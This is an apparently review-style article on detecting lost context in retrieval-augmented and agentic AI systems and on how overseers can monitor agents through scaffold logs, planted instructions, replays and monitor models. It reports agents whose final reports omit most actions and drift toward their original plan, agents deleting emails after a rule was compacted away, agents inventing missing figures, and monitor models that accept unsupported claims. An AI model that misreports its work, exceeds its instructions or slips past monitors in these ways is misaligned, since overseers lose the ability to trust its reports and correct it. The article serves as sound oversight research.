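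This comparison reuses the answer, so it needs one extra pass and no new text, but it requires the model's full probabilities. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that finding which of n documents mattered takes about n passes, and instead trains a smaller model to predict each document's influence.

A test that compares runs with and without documents should change only the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model scored 83.7% with no documents, about six points better than with normal search results. With true but off-topic passages, it abstained on all 147 questions. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the prompts with passages included an instruction to answer only from them, which the prompt without passages couldn't include.

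### Correcting uncertainty with a groundedness check

A groundedness checker measures how well a text supports an answer. It reads both and returns a score from 0 to 1. MiniCheck, for instance, is a model trained to check individual sentences against a document. Soudani and colleagues use such a score, or the divergence measure, to correct the uncertainty scores that failed their axioms:

U_cal = (k₄ − α) × U

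α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, q, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, q, r₂).

Here U is the original uncertainty, r₁ is the model's answer to question q without the documents c, and r₂ is its answer with them. E measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and R measures how well the documents support an answer. With MiniCheck, the best values of k₁ to k₄ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. The next table applies these values to two invented answers. The figure in the contract is 60 days in both cases.

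| | Grounded answer | Ungrounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract, r₁ | 30 days | 30 days |
| With the contract, r₂ | 60 days | 90 days |
| E(r₁, r₂) | 0 | 0 |
| R(c, q, r₁) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R(c, q, r₂) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| α | 0.8575 | 0.0925 |
| Multiplier, 1.20 − α | 0.3425 | 1.1075 |
| Uncertainty before | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Uncertainty after | 0.51 | 1.66 |

The two answers started with the same uncertainty, but the ungrounded one now has more than three times as much as the other. Nearly all of the difference comes from the groundedness check on r₂, because the other two terms together can change α by at most 0.10.

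The next table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B. The version based on token divergence used slightly different weights (0.05, 0.20, 0.75 and 1.30).

| Score and questions | Uncorrected | Token divergence | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.798 |
| Semantic entropy, PopQA | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.725 |
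| Eigenvalue score, Natural Questions | 0.639 | 0.668 | 0.736 |
| Eigenvalue score, TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.783 |
| Eigenvalue score, PopQA | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.722 |

MiniCheck raised AUROC by 3 to 10 points across four uncertainty scores and three question sets. Token divergence helped less and sometimes made the score worse. It measures whether the documents changed the probabilities, not whether they support the answer, and a misleading passage can also cause a large change.

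Even with MiniCheck, the correction often failed to raise uncertainty when it should have. When retrieval on PopQA changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the eigenvalue score rose in 33% of cases, compared with 21% without the correction. The correction multiplies uncertainty by at most 1.20, and a score of zero stays at zero, so samples that all repeat the same unsupported answer can keep a low score.

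The method also assumes that the documents are true. If the scaffold loads another supplier's contract that says 90 days, a checker would find strong support for "90 days" and the correction would make the system more confident.

### Separating support from truth

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address this by treating support and truth separately. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents imply it, and estimate the chance that it is true as

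P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true | unfaithful).

A groundedness checker called AlignScore estimates the chance that the claim is faithful to the documents. If it isn't, the claim must have come from the model's memory, so for long answers the method measures the probability of the same words with the documents removed. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true if it came from the documents and 30% if it came from memory. With an AlignScore of 0.9, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%. With an AlignScore of 0.1, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. An unsupported claim therefore gets a lower probability of being true but isn't automatically treated as false.

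On short questions, the gains were small. The method improved the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a score finds wrong answers, by 0.002 to 0.029 over the best ordinary uncertainty score for each of four small models. It added 1.7 seconds to answers that took 2.2 seconds to generate, and its performance levelled off after fitting on 100 to 300 labelled examples.

Checking whether documents support an answer isn't enough when the documents may be false. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore, which measures support, was then no better on its own than random choice at picking which answers to reject. The full method scored 0.813 on the precision–recall measure, versus 0.782 for the best ordinary score. But for this test the researchers changed how the method judged faithful claims so that it checked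 the documents against the model's memory. An overseer would have to suspect false documents in advance to make the same change, and the check would fail for facts the model never learned.

### When the answer doesn't change

If removing a document leaves the answer the same, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have already known the answer. Suppose a contract says 60 days. If the model answers "30 days" both with and without the contract, a groundedness checker will show that it ignored the contract. If it answers "60 days" both times, the checker will find full support, but neither the checker nor the removal test shows whether the model read the contract.

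Token probabilities can reveal an effect of the contract even when the answer stays the same. If the contract raises the probability of "60" from 0.70 to 0.97, the divergence is about 0.25, so the contract had some effect. If the probability was already 0.97 without the contract, the divergence is close to zero, and it remains unclear whether the model used the contract.

One way to settle it is to change the number in a copy of the contract to 75 and run the model again without letting it act. An answer of "75 days" would show that the model uses the contract, while "60 days" would show that it relies on memory or detected something wrong with the copy. This applies the method of the knowledge-conflict experiments to one document at a time.

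The ambiguity matters less for private information. A model can't have learned the terms of an unpublished contract in training, so if removing the contract makes no difference, the model is probably guessing. The same result would appear if the contract had never loaded, because both runs would then lack it. A divergence near zero is therefore a useful warning of lost context when only a particular document can answer the question.

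### Probes for unanswerable questions

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of a gap in a model's activations. The overseer collects answerable and unanswerable questions, records the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, and fits

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are the fitted weights. The probe then needs only one pass over the prompt, before the model writes anything.

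Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) found that such probes could transfer from one set of reading questions to another. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated this on six recent open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, and tried harder kinds of transfer.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | New questions from the same dataset | 0.94–0.98 |
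| Passages without the answer | Another dataset of the same kind | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths problems with missing quantities | Another dataset of the same kind | 0.77–0.97 |
| Questions that nobody can answer | Maths problems with missing quantities | 0.46–0.57 |
| Single questions | Conversations with missing details | 0.20–0.55 in three of four models |

The second row is the closest to lost context. One of its datasets replaced a necessary paragraph with the most similar paragraph that lacked the answer, and probes trained on the other dataset still scored 0.84 to 0.90 on it. A classifier given the words instead of the activations scored at chance on these pairs.

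The probe did not transfer reliably between maths problems and passages. At one choice of layer, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, but at another it fell as low as 0.17 for some combinations. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probe's signal has reversed.

The last row suggests that probes trained on single questions may be unreliable for agents, whose contexts build up over many turns. In these conversations, the user revealed one requirement at a time. The table gives results for the middle and later layers, where probes for single questions work best. In 74% to 98% of conversations, a probe trained on single questions indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did. Probes trained on similar conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier using only the words of the user's messages did about as well.

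Kamiński and colleagues then used the probes to decide when a model should abstain. With Qwen3.5-9B, the share of single questions handled correctly rose from 37.8% to 58.9%. Adding a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did better, at 63.6%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. For the two models examined in detail, a probe with a threshold set on other datasets flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions, even though it usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance. An overseer would therefore need to set the threshold on tasks like the agent's own.

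Other methods may transfer better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that performance on unseen datasets fell by an average of 30.2% for a trained classifier but only 7.4% for a method that uses a single direction in the model's activations. That test used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

### Attention to the context

Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, uses attention instead. For each attention component, or head, it calculates

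lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(output)),

where A(context) is the average attention per token of the original context and A(output) is the average per token that the model has already written. If these are 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A classifier takes the ratios of every head, averaged over the answer, and predicts whether the answer is consistent with the context.

Geissler and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on 13 datasets, which they combined into four groups. AUROC reached 0.82 on new questions from the same group but dropped by up to 16% on other groups. When the ratios covered only the retrieved passages, leaving out the question and the system instructions, the best AUROC was 0.77.

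The drop suggests that some of the original method's success did not depend on the documents. The classifier might learn, for example, that questions about finance often get wrong answers. Geissler and colleagues therefore prefer the less accurate version, since its signal comes only from the retrieved text. Even that signal can mislead an overseer, because a model can attend closely to the wrong contract.

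ReDeEP, a detector from 2025, compares how much the retrieved text and the model's own knowledge contribute to an answer. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that such detectors mainly test whether an answer fits the retrieved context, not whether it is true.

### How documents shift a model's activations

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, measured how far different documents shift a model's activations from their state with no document. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B on four question sets. Random documents caused the largest shifts, and relevant ones caused small shifts even when the model couldn't answer the question without them. A small shift, like an unchanged answer, therefore doesn't show whether the model used the document.

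Large shifts in activations coincided with abstention. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma could answer without documents, it abstained 97.6% of the time when given a random document. The version of Gemma without instruction training abstained only 3.8% of the time, and its activations hardly shifted. Much of the shift may therefore reflect the decision to abstain. If so, an overseer would learn little from measuring it that they couldn't learn from reading the reply.

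Near misses (distractors) were harder to detect than random documents. In Llama 4, random documents formed a separate group by the middle layers, while relevant documents and distractors stayed mixed until much later and had not fully separated by the last layer. Gemma had the same difficulty. On questions it couldn't answer alone, it gave a wrong answer 25.1% of the time with a distractor and 1.9% of the time with a random document.

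## What an overseer can monitor

Someone checking an agent's work usually starts with what the agent wrote, and how sure the agent sounds affects how much they trust the work. This makes tone a poor guide even when the agent has its full context.

### Confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table compares how well people's estimates and the models' token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

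| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it to people. In another experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's estimates changed with the wording. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

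When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to confidence helps with lost context only if the model's confidence falls when the context is missing. Without its Super Bowl passage, van Buuren's model gave the same wrong answer every time, so the matching wording would have been "I am sure".

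*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller effect. On a seven-point scale, people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions when an AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

Using an assistant doesn't correct this unless people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38%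 and 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

These assistants had instructions to persuade, so they may have been more insistent than an agent that has only lost a file. But the overseer of such an agent often gets no quick feedback either. If a contract fails to load and the agent invents a notice period, the overseer may not discover the error until the supplier objects.

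People also miss gaps when they can inspect the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a technology firm as they used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

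### Events the scaffold can record

The scaffold can record some things without interpreting the agent's prose. For coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish the plan and final report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool calls, which the scaffold records as they happen. The agent therefore does not choose the log's wording.

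| Event | What the scaffold can record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Empty search | The query and the number of results | Whether the information exists elsewhere |
| Tool error | The call and the error code | Whether the agent needed the result |
| Truncation | The length before and after the cut | Whether the missing part mattered |
| Compaction | The time, the full history and its replacement | Whether the replacement has what the next step needs |
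| Changed instructions | A fingerprint of the instruction text at each call | Whether someone intended the change |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. Comparing fingerprints takes almost no computation and would reveal an instruction file that stopped loading. Compaction is just as easy to log because the scaffold starts it.

Each of these records proves that something happened to the context, but not that the agent lost anything it needed. Some losses leave no such record. For example, a search that returns the wrong supplier's contract looks like a success in the scaffold, so detecting the error requires one of the sufficiency tests described earlier.

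### Signs in the agent's behaviour

An overseer can also check whether the agent's behaviour changes after a logged event. The agent may stop hedging, ask fewer questions or reverse a decision. These signs are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from individual cases, and each sign has other explanations. An agent may stop hedging because it has found the answer. It may also mention competing answers less as a task goes on, as happened in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

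An agent that loses context can ask more questions or fewer. In a pilot by Woolford and Suzuki, the pruning tool pi-vcc cut off the user's request without marking the cut. Five of ten runs with GPT-6.1 Terra stopped to ask the user to finish the message. The other five carried on, and none of them kept the agent's earlier plan. An overseer who watched only for fewer questions, or only for more, would have missed half of the runs.

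A reversed decision is a more specific sign. In the original session behind that study, the agent chose a way to intercept mouse copying. Compaction followed at entry 334 of the log, and at entry 381 the agent wrote that no such hook existed. Nothing it had read in between justified the change. Comparing the two statements would have exposed the problem before the user received a workaround.

But the agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which many commercial models hide or summarise. In the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of the logs contained any reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long. An overseer can make reversals easier to detect by having the agent record each decision and its reason in a file outside the context.

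### Asking the agent to restate its instructions

An overseer can also check more actively by asking the agent which constraints apply and where each of its claims came from. The overseer should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question doesn't remind the working agent of its rules and change the behaviour being tested.

The overseer also needs its own list of the rules, because an agent whose summary has dropped the instruction not to delete emails can list every rule it still has and appear to pass. The separate list of lasting instructions that Wang and colleagues used to repair summaries would also work here. Building that list for a history of 100,000 tokens took between 0.03 and 13 seconds, depending on how many messages the user had written.

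Even if an agent restates its constraints perfectly, it may not follow them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm constraints, then pressed them to make their proposals more novel or add components. Kruthof also asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of each conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, but many proposals no longer met the constraints.

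The share of pressured runs that broke or stretched a constraint after restating it correctly depended on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 judging, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 judging, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most cases were stretches, but people who rated a sample found outright violations in 36.6% of the pressured proposals, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. The brief was in the context throughout, so lost context did not cause these failures. A restatement check would have missed them.

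Failing the check doesn't prove a loss either. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training raised a model's compliance with a constraint from 4% to 90%, while its score for reporting the constraint fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The constraint came from training, not from the context, so the case is only loosely comparable, but the result shows that a model can follow a rule it doesn't report.

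Less evidence supports asking an agent for the source of each claim. It might have helped in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, where agents treated a summary's false verdict as something they had confirmed themselves. But one agent correctly named the summary as its source and still treated the verdict as settled. An overseer should ask for the supporting log entry and look it up. Citations alone may make matters worse, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak.

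### Planting a harmless instruction

Some developers give their agent a trivial standing instruction and watch for when it stops complying. *context canary*, a guide for users of coding agents, suggests "start every response with my name". If the name disappears, the agent may also have lost instructions that matter. Developers report that this works as an early warning and takes little effort, but no controlled test supports their reports.

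A planted instruction tests different things depending on where it is. According to the advice page *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), instructions in a file that the scaffold reloads survive compaction, while those from early in the conversation are the most likely to be lost. A line planted in the file therefore tests whether the agent still receives and follows the file. It can't show whether a summary has dropped something the user typed earlier, so testing that requires a line planted in an early message.

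The name may also disappear while the instruction is still in the context, because agents sometimes ignore parts of long instruction files. The scaffold can check for this by searching the context for the planted line. If the line is still there, the agent ignored it.

A more serious problem is that the planted instruction may outlast the real ones. An agent that starts every reply with a name leaves many examples in its recent messages, and it could keep copying them after the instruction itself is gone. Results from Wang and colleagues make this plausible. When they kept only the last five turns of a history, at most 0.4% of the instructions planted at the start survived, compared with 17.5% of the constraints in real coding tasks. They attribute the difference to agents restating the constraints in those tasks as they worked.

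Summaries also kept some kinds of instruction better than others. Rules about how to reach an answer or carry out an action survived least often, while preferences between equally good options tended to survive best. An instruction to use a name is closer to a preference, so its survival is weak evidence that a rule such as "run the tests before every commit" has survived too. A better test would be a harmless rule that applies only occasionally and is of the same kind as the important ones. For example, the user could ask the agent to note the name of any temporary file before deleting it.

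### Replaying a step with the full record

The strongest evidence that losing context changed an agent's behaviour comes from running the same step with and without that context. An overseer can do this after a compaction in four steps.

1. Save the full history and the state of the files just before the compaction.
2. Let the agent continue from the shortened context, but hold back any action that is hard to undo.
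3. Start a copy of the agent from the saved state with the full history.
4. Compare what the two agents do.

Woolford and Suzuki's experiment is a controlled version of this check. The task and files were the same in every run, so they can't explain why the agent always kept its plan when it had the full history but often lost it after compaction.

A single pair of runs could still mislead an overseer. Even with the default summary, the agent kept the plan in more than a third of runs, so one replay could easily have shown no problem. For a less settled choice, two agents with the full history might also disagree. An overseer can measure this ordinary variation by replaying the full-history version more than once.

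Comparing only the next action is faster, but the effects of a loss may appear much later. In the original session, the agent made its contradictory statement 47 log entries after compaction. Comparing finished work takes longer, and Woolford and Suzuki's full-history runs lasted 42 to 117 minutes.

The replay also needs room for the full history. Compaction typically starts when only 5% to 10% of the window is left, which may be enough for one short step but not for an hour of work. Woolford and Suzuki had to enlarge the model's window from 176,128 to 524,288 tokens. They also had to keep the model's identifier unchanged, because Pi resends earlier reasoning only when the identifier matches. With a different identifier, the full-history run would have lost the reasoning that contained the plan.

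When the overseer suspects that a particular item is missing, it can restore only that item. In their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction while keeping the summary and mailbox the same, which cut sessions with unapproved deletions by more than half. This kind of replay fits in the normal context window, but the overseer has to know what to restore.

### Why most alarms can be false

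Replays take too much compute to run at every step, so an overseer would normally use a less demanding detector to choose which steps to replay. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if context losses are rare.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and loses something important at 20 of them. A detector catches 80% of the losses and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 980 steps. That gives 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the 114 alarms are real. Now suppose that 100 of the steps follow a logged event, such as a tool error or a compaction, and that 18 of the losses occur in those steps.

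| | All steps | After a logged event | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Losses | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Real alarms | 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| False alarms | 98 | 8.2 | 89.8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 64% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every column. An alarm multiplies the odds of a loss by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, but the starting odds are 20 to 980 over all steps and 18 to 82 after a logged event. For 64% of its alarms to be correct over all 1,000 steps, the detector would have to cut its misfires from 10% to below 1%.

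An overseer that checks only after logged events misses an average of 5.6 losses instead of 4, because it never examines the two that did not follow one. The benefit also depends on how many losses follow a logged event. If only five of the 20 did, about 30% of the alarms would be real and 15 losses would go unexamined. This could happen to an agent whose main problem is a search tool that returns plausible but wrong documents.

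Real detectors may be worse than the invented one. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy at separating right answers from wrong ones, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. If the scores for sound and unsound steps followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would falsely flag about 38% of sound steps when set to catch 80% of the losses. Only 4% of its alarms would be real if it checked all 1,000 steps, and 31% if it checked only after logged events. These figures are only a rough guide, because detecting a wrong answer isn't the same as detecting lost context.

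An overseer can check more often when context is more likely to have been lost. After a compaction, it might always compare the list of instructions with the new context, and replay a step if something is missing. At other times, it could check a random sample of steps, which would also help estimate how many losses the event log misses.

### The agent's report and the full log

An overseer who reads only the agent's summary of its work can't find what the summary leaves out. If compaction removed the rule against deleting emails, the agent may honestly report that it cleaned up the inbox and not mention breaking a rule, because the rule was no longer in its context.

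Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 355,942 tool calls and found that the agents' final reports referred to about one action in 11. A model given only the reports recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the logs. Much of this omission is reasonable, since nobody wants a report that lists every file the agent opened. But reports from sessions that later needed human correction covered no less of the work than the others, so an overseer could not have identified those sessions by how much their reports left out.

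The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. Such a departure is one reason to check for lost context, but an overseer who relies on the reports could miss it.

A better interface doesn't solve the problem if it relies on the agent's own account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. The researchers based these marks on the agent's trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded as complete in the trace got a green tick. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. But when people accepted a wrong result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

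An overseer with independent access to the full log avoids this dependence, but reading the log takes time. In that study, people spent nearly four minutes on each result, against a target of at most five, and many found the traces too long. The coding sessions averaged about 65 tool calls, and some agents run for far longer. A log also holds whatever the agent read, including private files and passwords, so it has to be stored safely and access to it controlled.

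An automated overseer can read logs faster than a person, but it may accept too many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check agents' claims against the logs, then compared its verdicts with a person's on 99 claims. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims the person found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Code can check simple claims more reliably, for example by searching the log for a test command when the agent reports that the tests passed.

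An overseer model can also perform worse on long logs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Five did as well or better on the long transcripts, but two lost up to 39 percentage points and ended barely above chance. Their results on short transcripts did not predict this drop, so an overseer model needs testing on logs as long as the ones it will read.

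If the log doesn't fit in the overseer's context window, the overseer's scaffold may compact it, and the overseer can then lose the same instruction the agent lost. Splitting the log into sections avoids compaction but can separate a rule from the action that breaks it. The scaffold should therefore attach the user's original instructions to every section and record its own truncations and compactions.
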